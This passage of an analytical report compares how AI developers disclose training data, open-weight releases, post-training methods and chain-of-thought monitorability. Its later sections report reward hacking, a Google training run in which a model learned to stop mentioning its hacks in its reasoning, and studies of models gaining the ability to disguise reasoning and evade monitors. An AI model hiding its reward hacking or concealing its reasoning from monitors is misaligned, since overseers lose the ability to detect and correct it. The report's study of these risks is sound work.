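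The weights also strongly affect the scores. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the total to safety evaluation and critical risks such as cyberattacks, and 20% to the sections on data and on hardware, software and energy combined. A developer could therefore disclose nothing about training inputs and still score 80%. The paper mentions 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36.

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, gives xAI a score of about 80%, while the 2025 transparency index gave it 14 out of 100. Part of the difference may come from newer documents, since the index scored Grok 3 and the *Atlas* reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1. But the two projects also use very different questions and standards, so neither score can be taken as a measure of xAI's openness about training.

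Human scorers can instead use a language model to check their own work. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *MÖVE* for a benchmark of models for the German public sector. They scored 39 models on 21 questions based mainly on the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They gave each answer two points if it was clear and verifiable, one if it was partial and none if the information was missing. They accepted evidence only from the developer's website, model cards or research papers.

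Two people scored the answers independently. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored them, and its scores differed from the human result for 27.4% of the answers, or about 224 of 819. A team member reviewed those answers and corrected the scores where necessary. The human result could have been wrong in some of these cases, so 27.4% is not the agent's error rate. Because the review covered only disagreements, it would have missed any mistakes that the humans and the agent shared.

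Wan and colleagues ran a more direct test for the 2025 transparency index. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. Human researchers separately searched the same kinds of sources, and team members then compared the findings for each indicator.

On average, the agent missed information that the human researchers had found on 8 of the 100 indicators per company and added information they had overlooked on 13. It added more than it missed for five of the six companies, and for Alibaba both numbers were 16. The researchers' mistakes were mostly omissions, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't. The agent saved searching time, but an expert still had to sort the useful findings from the rest.

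### Why facts about training are the hard part

The agent's extra findings were mostly about how companies release their models and how people use them. For each company, it added information on 3 to 14 of these downstream indicators but on at most one upstream indicator. It also missed up to 8 upstream indicators on which the humans had found something.

Wan and colleagues think the two kinds of information require different skills. Policies and product details are scattered over many web pages, which an agent can search faster than a person. Facts about training tend to be in a few long documents that someone has to read closely. An agent that finds a number but misses a qualification, such as which stage of training it covers, will record the wrong fact.

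The agent also had very little to find, since four of the six companies ended up with three upstream points or fewer. Models newer than Claude 4 may be better at reading a long technical report, but they can't extract a figure that the company left out.

The scores from Dalerci and colleagues show how much less developers publish about training than about other subjects, even when people do the reading.

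| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% |
| Model identification | 93.6% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 48.4% |
| Computing resources and energy | 11.5% |

The 48.4% for training and data includes many partial answers. Only 7 of the 39 models came with full documentation of how the developer had selected and prepared the data, and about half came with no information about measures against unsuitable data. On computing and energy, the average model earned about 0.7 of the six available points. Models from companies that had signed the EU's code of practice earned 5.6% of these points, compared with 16.7% for the others, possibly because the second group included more models with open weights.

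A model card's training section can be full without saying where the data came from. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten cards closely. All ten gave some account of training or evaluation, but none explained where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed the training data. If a section lists only batch sizes, learning rates and test scores, an automated audit will still correctly record that the card covers training.

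Modified models are the hardest to document because another company may hold the missing facts. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, which Nous Research made by fine-tuning a Mistral model, scored lowest in the *MÖVE* comparison, with 18 out of 42. Dalerci and colleagues note that groups that fine-tune other developers' models usually describe their own changes but do not repeat what the original developer disclosed about data and computing. Nous Research could have copied Mistral's public information into its own card but could not have supplied facts that Mistral had kept secret.

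## Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3: whether open weights bring open training information

Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 with a count of training tokens but no list of the datasets used. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 with its training data. Anyone can download the weights of all three, so the label "open weights" is a poor guide to how much their developers disclosed.

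### Three releases, item by item

| Item | Llama 4 (Meta) | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, after the user accepts a licence and gives personal details | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token count | About 40 trillion (Scout) and 22 trillion (Maverick) | 36 trillion | About 6 trillion |
| Data sources | Broad categories and three Meta products | Subject categories | Documented |
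| The data itself | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | No, only code for running the model | No | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | Yes |
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Meta's licence is narrower. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate commercial agreement, according to TechTarget.

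Meta named Facebook, Instagram and its Meta AI chatbot as sources of user data, but Stanford CRFM recorded no named public dataset or licensor in the company's answers. Meta answered "Not disclosed" to all three of the index's questions about data processing. Yet the article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta's team removed the half of the training examples that other Llama models predicted most easily. Disclosing this one step wouldn't have earned Meta a point, because the standard requires developers to disclose every processing method.

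*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts Qwen 3's training data at 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, twice as many tokens as the previous generation. It lists kinds of content, such as code, books and synthetic data, but not where Alibaba got them, and the scorers in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave the passage no point for data acquisition methods. Meta earned that point with an answer of similar length because it said which data were public, licensed or from its own products.

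Ai2 published three datasets for the base model, along with data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to all of them. The names of the three base datasets give their sizes as 5.5 trillion, 100 billion and 100 billion tokens, a total of 5.7 trillion. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* gives the total as six trillion. Readers can download the files to count the tokens, search for a particular website, measure the share of each language or look for questions from a test later used to evaluate the model.

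The Swiss AI Initiative has made a similar release, Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in Ai2's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model outperformed Apertus 70B and came within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trailed Qwen on both subjects. So a developer can publish everything and still build a competitive model of moderate size. These tests can't show whether a company with a much stronger model would lose customers by doing the same.

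### What readers can learn from the weights alone

Open weights come with a description of the model's architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. Anyone who downloads them can see how many parameters and layers the model has and, if it is a mixture of experts, how many experts. Some model names also include parameter counts. For example, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, a programming model from Alibaba, has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token.

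Four questions in the 2025 transparency index cover a model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, the models it depends on and the computing needed to run it. The five companies with open-weight flagship models earned 80% of the points on these questions, and the eight others earned 13%. Wan and colleagues report that five companies described their architecture in detail. The scores by topic imply that these were the five with open weights, which already reveal most of a model's architecture.

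A reader can't tell how a developer trained a model by inspecting its weights. For Llama 4, some of that information is in Meta's public statements, which *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) compiles. Meta said it trained the part of the model that processes images separately, alongside a Llama language model whose weights it kept fixed. Meta also described a technique called MetaP for choosing settings such as the learning rate of each layer.

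Weights become more informative when the developer adds a few numbers. Both Llama 4 models have 17 billion active parameters, so with Meta's token counts the rule of thumb for compute gives

6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for Scout and about 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. The first factor is visible in the download. Meta had to volunteer the second.

Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* argues that public parameters, documentation and evaluation tools allow "independent verification". Outsiders can verify what a model can do by running their own tests without asking Alibaba, but they can't verify the 36 trillion training tokens. Alibaba has also released some models only in finished form. The European Open Source AI Index found no base version of Qwen3-Coder (the model before post-training), so researchers can't compare the two versions to see what post-training changed.

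Intermediate checkpoints make training itself open to inspection. With the first version of its model in 2024, Ai2 released more than 500 of them at intervals of 1,000 steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). It also released the training metrics and tools that show which data the model read at each step. These are nearly the materials that a verifier needs for proof-of-learning, the method of checking a training run by repeating parts of it. One of the models, with 7 billion parameters, has "2T" in its name for two trillion tokens. If 500 checkpoints divided that run evenly, each interval covered about 4 billion tokens, and repeating one would take

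6 × 7 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At the chip speed implied by IBM's figures for Granite, this check would take about 240 GPU-hours, or $550 at IBM's price. A university group could afford several. Even this much material can leave out experiments that the developer abandoned before the main run, and only the developer can report those.

### The open and closed averages

In the 2025 transparency index, the five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. Bommasani and colleagues say that openness is associated with transparency but does not guarantee it. The scores are better evidence for the lack of a guarantee than for the association.

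IBM's score of 95 raises the open average a great deal, and Writer's 72 is an outlier in the closed group. Without these two companies, the four remaining open developers average 39 and the closed ones average 30. But the median is higher for the closed group, at 37, than for the open group, at 32.

The scores also vary so much that a gap of 15 points is weak evidence. The standard deviation is about 29.8 points among the open developers and 19.7 among the closed ones, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

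√(29.8²/5 + 19.7²/8) ≈ 15.

The gap is therefore about as large as chance alone would typically produce. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the index's team chose the 13 companies for their importance rather than at random.

Questions about training separate the two groups more clearly. In 2023, the open developers earned 53% of the upstream points and the closed ones 9%. The topics changed in 2025, so a comparison is only approximate. The table below uses 26 questions from each edition. The 2023 questions cover data, data labour, data access and computing, and the 2025 questions cover data acquisition, data properties and computing. The table leaves out the 2023 questions on privacy and copyright measures and the 2025 questions on data processing.

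| Share of the 26 points | Open developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 7% |
| 2025 | 44% | 15% |
| 2025, without IBM and Writer | 30% | 7% |

Open developers still disclose more about training on average, but the difference has become less consistent. In 2023, every open developer earned more upstream points than any closed one. In 2025, Alibaba earned four of the 26 upstream points, while Google, which did not release Gemini's weights, earned five. Wan and colleagues divide the open developers into two groups: IBM and AI21, which average 81 on the whole index, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which average 30. The second group's models are more widely used.

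Some of the narrowing comes from the choice of companies. Hugging Face, which had the highest upstream score in 2023, is not in the 2025 edition. The team now excludes non-profit and academic developers, so neither Ai2 nor the Swiss AI Initiative can raise the open average. Meta is the only company in the open group in both editions, and its upstream score fell from 14 out of 32 to 7 out of 34.

The labels also apply to only one model per company. Mistral counts as closed because it did not release the weights of its flagship, Mistral Medium 3, although it releases the weights of other models. Google and OpenAI also release the weights of models other than their flagships.

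The four open developers other than IBM did not release their training code. A company normally owns the code its engineers write, which makes code easier to share than data in that respect. Copyright and privacy therefore explain less of this omission than the companies' wish to protect their methods does.

### Definitions and scales of openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It sets a single threshold with three requirements. The developer must release the parameters under terms that allow any use, release the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and provide enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". This information must include a full description of all the data, a list of the public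 data and where to find it, and a list of any data that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee.

Llama 4 falls short on all three parts of the definition. Qwen 3 has a suitable licence but fails on code and data. Olmo 3 appears to meet the whole definition, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists an earlier OLMo among the models that passed a trial by volunteers. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Its licence forbids certain uses of the model but doesn't restrict information about how it was trained. A model can therefore fail the definition even when its developer is very transparent about training.

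The transparency index includes a question on whether others could assemble the same data. Its standard includes OSI's requirements to list public and obtainable data, but not the requirement for a full description. Of the five open developers, only IBM earned the point, even under this easier standard.

A single threshold can't distinguish a release that nearly passes from one that offers only weights. The Linux Foundation proposed the Model Openness Framework, which grades releases in three tiers (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, 2025). The lowest tier covers the weights and basic documents, the middle one adds code, and the highest adds the training data.

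The European Open Source AI Index breaks openness down further. Its 2026 version lists 12 features, down from the 15 described at its launch, covering the data, weights, code, documentation and licence. Unlike the transparency index, it has no questions about risks or usage policies. Its founders, the language researchers Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld, began with a survey of alternatives to ChatGPT, *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023). Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which also comes in degrees and has several components.

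In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 entries, apparently from most to least open. The table shows some of them alongside any scores they received in the transparency index. The scores for Llama 2 and BLOOMZ are from 2023, and the rest are from 2025.

| Entry | Position among 123 | Transparency index score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | Not scored |
| BLOOMZ | 3 | 53 |
| Olmo 3 | 4 | Not scored |
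| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 32 |
| IBM Granite | 71 | 95 |
| Llama 4 | 86 | 31 |
| AI21 Jamba | 87 | 66 |
| Llama 2 | 103 | 54 |
| Qwen | 118 | 26 |

The Granite and Jamba entries are for later versions than the transparency index scored, and the Qwen entry gives no version. Small differences in position mean little. The twelve entries from 90th to 101st are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that they are tied.

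Llama 2 beat BLOOMZ by one point in Stanford's 2023 transparency index but ranks 100 places below it in the European index. EleutherAI and other critics who thought Stanford's index undervalued BLOOMZ's released data would prefer this ranking, although Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's choice of features is no more neutral than Stanford's. Granite ranks lower than one would expect from its 95 points, probably because IBM answered most questions in a report and let selected outsiders see its data, while the European index is based on whether anyone can download the data.

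The European index sometimes cites documents about a different model. For Olmo 3's hardware, for example, it links to a 2024 conference paper from before Olmo 3 existed.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rates openness on another scale. When it launched its openness index, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the OLMo family the top score, 89 out of 100, and gave 67 to Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2. It singled out OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example of a model with open weights and a permissive licence but little other disclosure. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*, Olmo 3 scores 3 out of 3 for disclosing its data but only 1 for the data's licence, which requires users to credit Ai2. The licence matters to a business that wants to reuse the data, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the data contains.

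### The leading open-weight models of 2026

For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that OSI's definition asks for. This result depends on which releases count as notable, because Olmo 3's released data would meet that requirement on any ordinary reading. Mozilla's own introduction also praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

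Mozilla also lists ten points as "the OSI definition", but they come from the older definition for software and none mentions training data, so readers can't repeat the check with the criteria Mozilla printed. The finding is still believable for popular commercial releases, since Llama 4 and Qwen 3 would both fail.

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most used models had licences it approves, but warns that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI.

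The strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, came out in July, and *AI Openness Report* (Lwin, 2026) described it as a frontier-level model. The European index ranks neither model, but it places the older Kimi K2.5 82nd. Other large models from the past year or so rank nearby, with DeepSeek V3.2 74th, GLM-5 88th and Mistral Large 3 96th. Moonshot may have disclosed more or less about its newer models, but none of these developers came close to Ai2's level of disclosure with the models listed.

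### Whether to describe the data or release it

OSI's decision to accept a description of training data instead of the data itself divided people who otherwise agree about open source. Traditional open-source software comes with its source code, and critics regard training data as an essential part of a model's source. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* quotes Zaitsev, who argues that a model is not open source unless its training data is freely available to everyone. According to Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, other critics say that secret data also makes a model harder to reproduce and its security harder to judge.

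OSI replies that data and source code play different roles. Someone who wants to modify a trained model usually starts from its weights and continues training, and the volunteers who helped write the definition considered the code more useful for this than the original data. OSI adds that a developer may be allowed to train on data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records. With a detailed description of that data, a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. OSI argues that requiring full release of training data would reduce open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

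OSI is less lenient than critics sometimes suggest, though its documents are not quite consistent. In its definition, OSI asks for descriptions and lists of training data, but in its FAQ it says that developers must also share any data that others can freely copy and redistribute. Under that reading, developers can withhold only data that has some legal or practical obstacle to sharing.

A developer's description of its training data is hard to check. The test is whether a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system, and the only sure way to find out is to build one. If Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained once on its 5.7 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating that run at IBM's chip speed and price would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours and cost $3.6 million, which few people will spend to check a description. Searching a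 published dataset for a missing source or a benchmark question costs far less and can answer questions that the developer never considered.

Releasing training data also carries risks. The Data Provenance Initiative found that licence labels on public datasets are often wrong, so a developer that republishes a large collection may spread work whose creators never agreed to it. The developer also can't easily recall personal information once others have copied the files. It could reduce these risks by publishing what it may lawfully share and letting independent researchers inspect the rest, which would also let outsiders check its description of the data.

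The legal argument explains only part of what Meta and Alibaba left out. Copyright law may well prevent them from republishing books or news articles, but it does not stop them from listing the public datasets they used or describing their filters. Both companies would fail OSI's standard even if every critic accepted that describing the data is enough. The European Open Source AI Index makes a related complaint about Mistral, which signed a letter from OSI supporting open data and then released its Mistral 3 models without the data.

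## DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 4: what is said about reinforcement learning and safety training

Ai2 released the data for Olmo 3's post-training along with its pretraining text. Few other developers do, although post-training largely determines whether a model follows instructions, works through a hard problem or refuses a dangerous request. A developer could disclose eight facts about this stage:

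- how many examples people wrote or ranked, and who those people were
- what earned a reward in reinforcement learning
- which tasks and environments the model practised in (an environment is a setting such as a code repository or a simulated web browser)
- post-training's share of the total compute
- which other models supplied outputs to train on
- which written rules the developer trained the model to follow
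- what data it used to make the model safe
- whether training rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, which models such as o3 produce before they answer

The table covers the first seven facts for four cases. It leaves out Gemini 4 Argon because Google's most useful disclosure about that model is about written reasoning.

| Fact | InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | Claude (Anthropic, 2025–26) |
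|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | Disclosed | Partly: sizes of datasets, little about the people | Partly: mentions human trainers | Partly: mentions contractors and labelling services |
| Reward signals | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly: for safety only | Partly: human and AI feedback |
| Tasks and environments | Partly: types of prompt | Partly: types and numbers of tasks | Not | Not |
| Share of compute | Calculable: under 2% | Calculable: about 5% | Not | Not |
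| Other models' outputs | Disclosed: OpenAI's own models | Disclosed: DeepSeek's own models | Partly: for safety only | Partly: mentions data generated inside the company |
| Written rules | Partly: extracts from labellers' instructions | Partly: mentions safety guidelines | Partly: public behaviour rules, extracts from safety rules | Disclosed: a constitution |
| Safety data | Partly: mixed with other rankings | Partly: amount and type | Partly: how OpenAI made it | Partly: mentions data generated from the constitution |

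### InstructGPT: a recipe with its quantities

InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues described both the training algorithm and the people who produced the data for it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used in fine-tuning, and for another 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The paper includes extracts from the contractors' instructions, the results of a survey on their backgrounds, and how often they agreed with one another (about 73% of the time).

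OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. In the reinforcement learning that followed, InstructGPT learned to write answers with high scores, while a penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

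Ouyang and colleagues also reported the compute. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day). Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so post-training added less than 2%. OpenAI kept the prompts private because most came from customers. But a competent team could have repeated the procedure with its own prompts, and readers knew whose preferences the model had learned.

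### DeepSeek-R1: the method without the data

DeepSeek's paper on R1 is the fullest account of reinforcement learning that any of the companies in the 2025 transparency index published for its flagship model at the time. The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's main runs, and each receives a reward r. The algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

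Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal. The older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO avoids that extra computation.

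DeepSeek used simple rules to reward reasoning. A program checked the model's final answers in mathematics against the known ones and ran its code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it expected the model to find ways to get high scores from them without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

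DeepSeek first applied this to its base model without any fine-tuning on examples. The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition for American school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for staying in one language.
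3. It had the resulting model generate answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, adding reward models for helpfulness and safety.

In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek disclosed that the last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the helpfulness and safety reward models only for the final 400, because longer training against reward models led to reward hacking. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Another team would struggle to infer these details from the finished weights.

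DeepSeek also described two methods that failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the result, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried tree search, which helped computers master Go, but language has too many possible continuations at each point. Publishing negative results like these saves others time and money, but the transparency index has no question about them.

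DeepSeek withheld its training code and most of the data used in this procedure: the questions, the fine-tuning examples and the safety labels. In January 2025, about a week after R1's release, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing data and code. So DeepSeek's description was good enough to start from, but the release was not reproducible.

The compute figures for R1 are complete enough to calculate the share used for reinforcement learning and the associated fine-tuning. These stages took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of about 2.78 million for the base model, or about 5% of the total, which is more than twice InstructGPT's share. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the share for o3 was 5% or 50%, so a "training" total that covers only pretraining could be nearly right or could miss half the compute.

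### o3 and Claude: rules in public, rewards in private

OpenAI states in o3's system card that it trained the model by large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The card describes the data in broad categories, including material from human trainers, but does not give the tasks, the rewards for solving them or the amount of training. Ouyang and colleagues report several of these details for a much weaker model.

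OpenAI has been more open about one part of o3's safety training. In December 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on "deliberative alignment", a way of teaching a reasoning model the company's safety rules. They give a model trained only to be helpful a risky request with the relevant rules, and it reasons about how the rules apply before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results and discards the poor ones.

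The team then removes the rules from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the grader rates as compliant. The method needs no answers written by people. Guan and colleagues included extracts from the rules, but OpenAI did not release the full rules or the dataset. Its public Model Spec describes more generally how its models should behave.

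Guan and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the grader during reinforcement learning to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. But the fine-tuning step does train the model to produce a certain kind of reasoning, so it would be too broad to say that OpenAI does not train the chain of thought.

DeepSeek graded R1's reasoning during training. One reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language, and DeepSeek found that this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The safety reward in the last stage also covered the whole response, including the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has committed to avoiding this kind of direct pressure, because even training for shorter or more readable reasoning could make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.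 By publishing its rewards, DeepSeek was more open than its competitors about a practice that some of them consider a mistake, and made it possible for readers to debate that practice.

Anthropic has published more about the rules than any other developer. In January 2026 it released a long new constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have and how Claude should weigh them. Anthropic says Claude uses this document to generate training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible answers.

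The constitution shows what Anthropic is aiming for and lets anyone compare Claude's behaviour with it, but not how much training went into each passage or what the reward was when two of its values conflicted. Two companies could therefore train on the same constitution and end up with quite different models. The training sections of Anthropic's system cards provide little of this information. The Claude Opus 4 card lists human feedback, training on written principles and training for selected character traits, but gives no quantities for any of them.

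### Gemini 4 Argon: a mistake that Google measured

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant to stop reward hacking, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model seems to have learned mostly to stop mentioning reward hacking.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the safety report Google published for Argon. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

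To see what this means for someone monitoring the model, take 100 hacks at the start and suppose that their number rose by the same 26% as the telltale features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacks that a reader of the reasoning would miss increased about fourfold. Suspicious words fell by 61%, so someone who counted only those would have concluded that the penalty was working. Openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, presumably because the model could still admit to a hack in fewer or milder words.

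Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although one pair of runs is limited evidence. The affected run was small, and Google stated that it was "not part of any production model", so the figures are evidence about a training practice but do not measure Argon itself.

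Experiments had already shown that punishing a model for what it writes can make it hide its intentions. A company's account of its own accident adds evidence that this can happen when nobody intends it. The account also gives other developers a reason to check their own systems and an effect size to look for. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

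OpenAI has reported similar accidents. During reinforcement learning, it had accidentally shown graders the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and two smaller ones. It found no clear loss in how well it could monitor the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The two companies' results are compatible, since the effect probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and how long it lasts. A reader who had only one of the reports could easily have concluded that accidental grading is always harmful or that it never is.

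Even if a company doesn't let its graders see a model's reasoning, it can't promise that training leaves the reasoning unchanged. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is about rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted, but it also lists several other threats. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how it writes answers can also change how it writes its reasoning.

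### What OpenAI found about the causes

A company could avoid every accident of this kind and still end up with a model whose reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. They measured how well a model performs without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. These abilities can let a model leave out its reasoning or disguise it.

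Better pretraining improved performance without written reasoning. The measure of pretraining here is perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity went with more ability to solve problems silently, and so did some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

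This is more pessimistic than OpenAI's view a year earlier, when *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce how well researchers could monitor the company's models. The two studies are compatible. The earlier one tested monitoring directly, while the later one measured abilities that a model could use to defeat monitoring, and a model that can disguise its reasoning may not do so.

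GPT-6 Astra came out between the two studies. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's description of "a substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the model through its reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI attributes the decrease to greater capability and denies that a change of architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning caused it. The commentary objects that this explanation leaves out the pretraining data, which may now contain many accounts of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

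Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's denial that a change to Astra's architecture improved its silent reasoning, because the design is undisclosed. News reports have described Astra as a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers several times and so allows more silent computation. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes do improve silent reasoning, so OpenAI's denial applies only to Astra. OpenAI could support it by letting an outside evaluator compare versions with and without the change.

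Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to report this kind of change. The paper also recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of reasoning. OpenAI reported the decline and released the model. Pachocki is one of the advisers on the November study.

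In response to the study, draganover (2026) asks in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that every leading developer publish, as OpenAI has, how the perplexity of its base models relates to the length of the tasks they can complete without written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores. Outsiders could learn something important about the effects of pretraining from such a curve without seeing the data, much as OpenAI's graph for GPT-4 showed that the company could predict loss without revealing the compute.

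### The most useful fact is also the hardest to check

Davies and Bearman scored 21 facts that developers could disclose about written reasoning, rating each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One of these facts, whether training put pressure on the reasoning, got 5 for how informative it would be and 1 for whether outsiders could verify it. It got 2 each for the state of measurement methods, the technical effort for the developer, and the likelihood that companies would agree. Its total was 12 out of 25, and only one of the 21 facts scored lower.

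They therefore left it out of the five disclosures they recommend. The first is access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant facts about the architecture. The other four are results: how readable the reasoning is, whether it reflects the computation behind the answer, how much harmful behaviour gets past a monitor, and how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching the model's actions. In their audit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully reported the fifth and partly reported the first four.

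The choice is sensible for a list that companies might adopt soon, but it depends on adding up scores on five equally weighted criteria. If informativeness were the only criterion, training pressure would be among the first choices. Two of the original version's authors assigned and reviewed the scores without making independent ratings, and Davies and Bearman warn that close rankings are only indicative.

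Measured results also can't show why something changed, and they depend on the comparison a company chooses. In the Argon report, Google found that Argon could control its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Cheng observes, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any other current model. Nobody had noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test did not yet exist.

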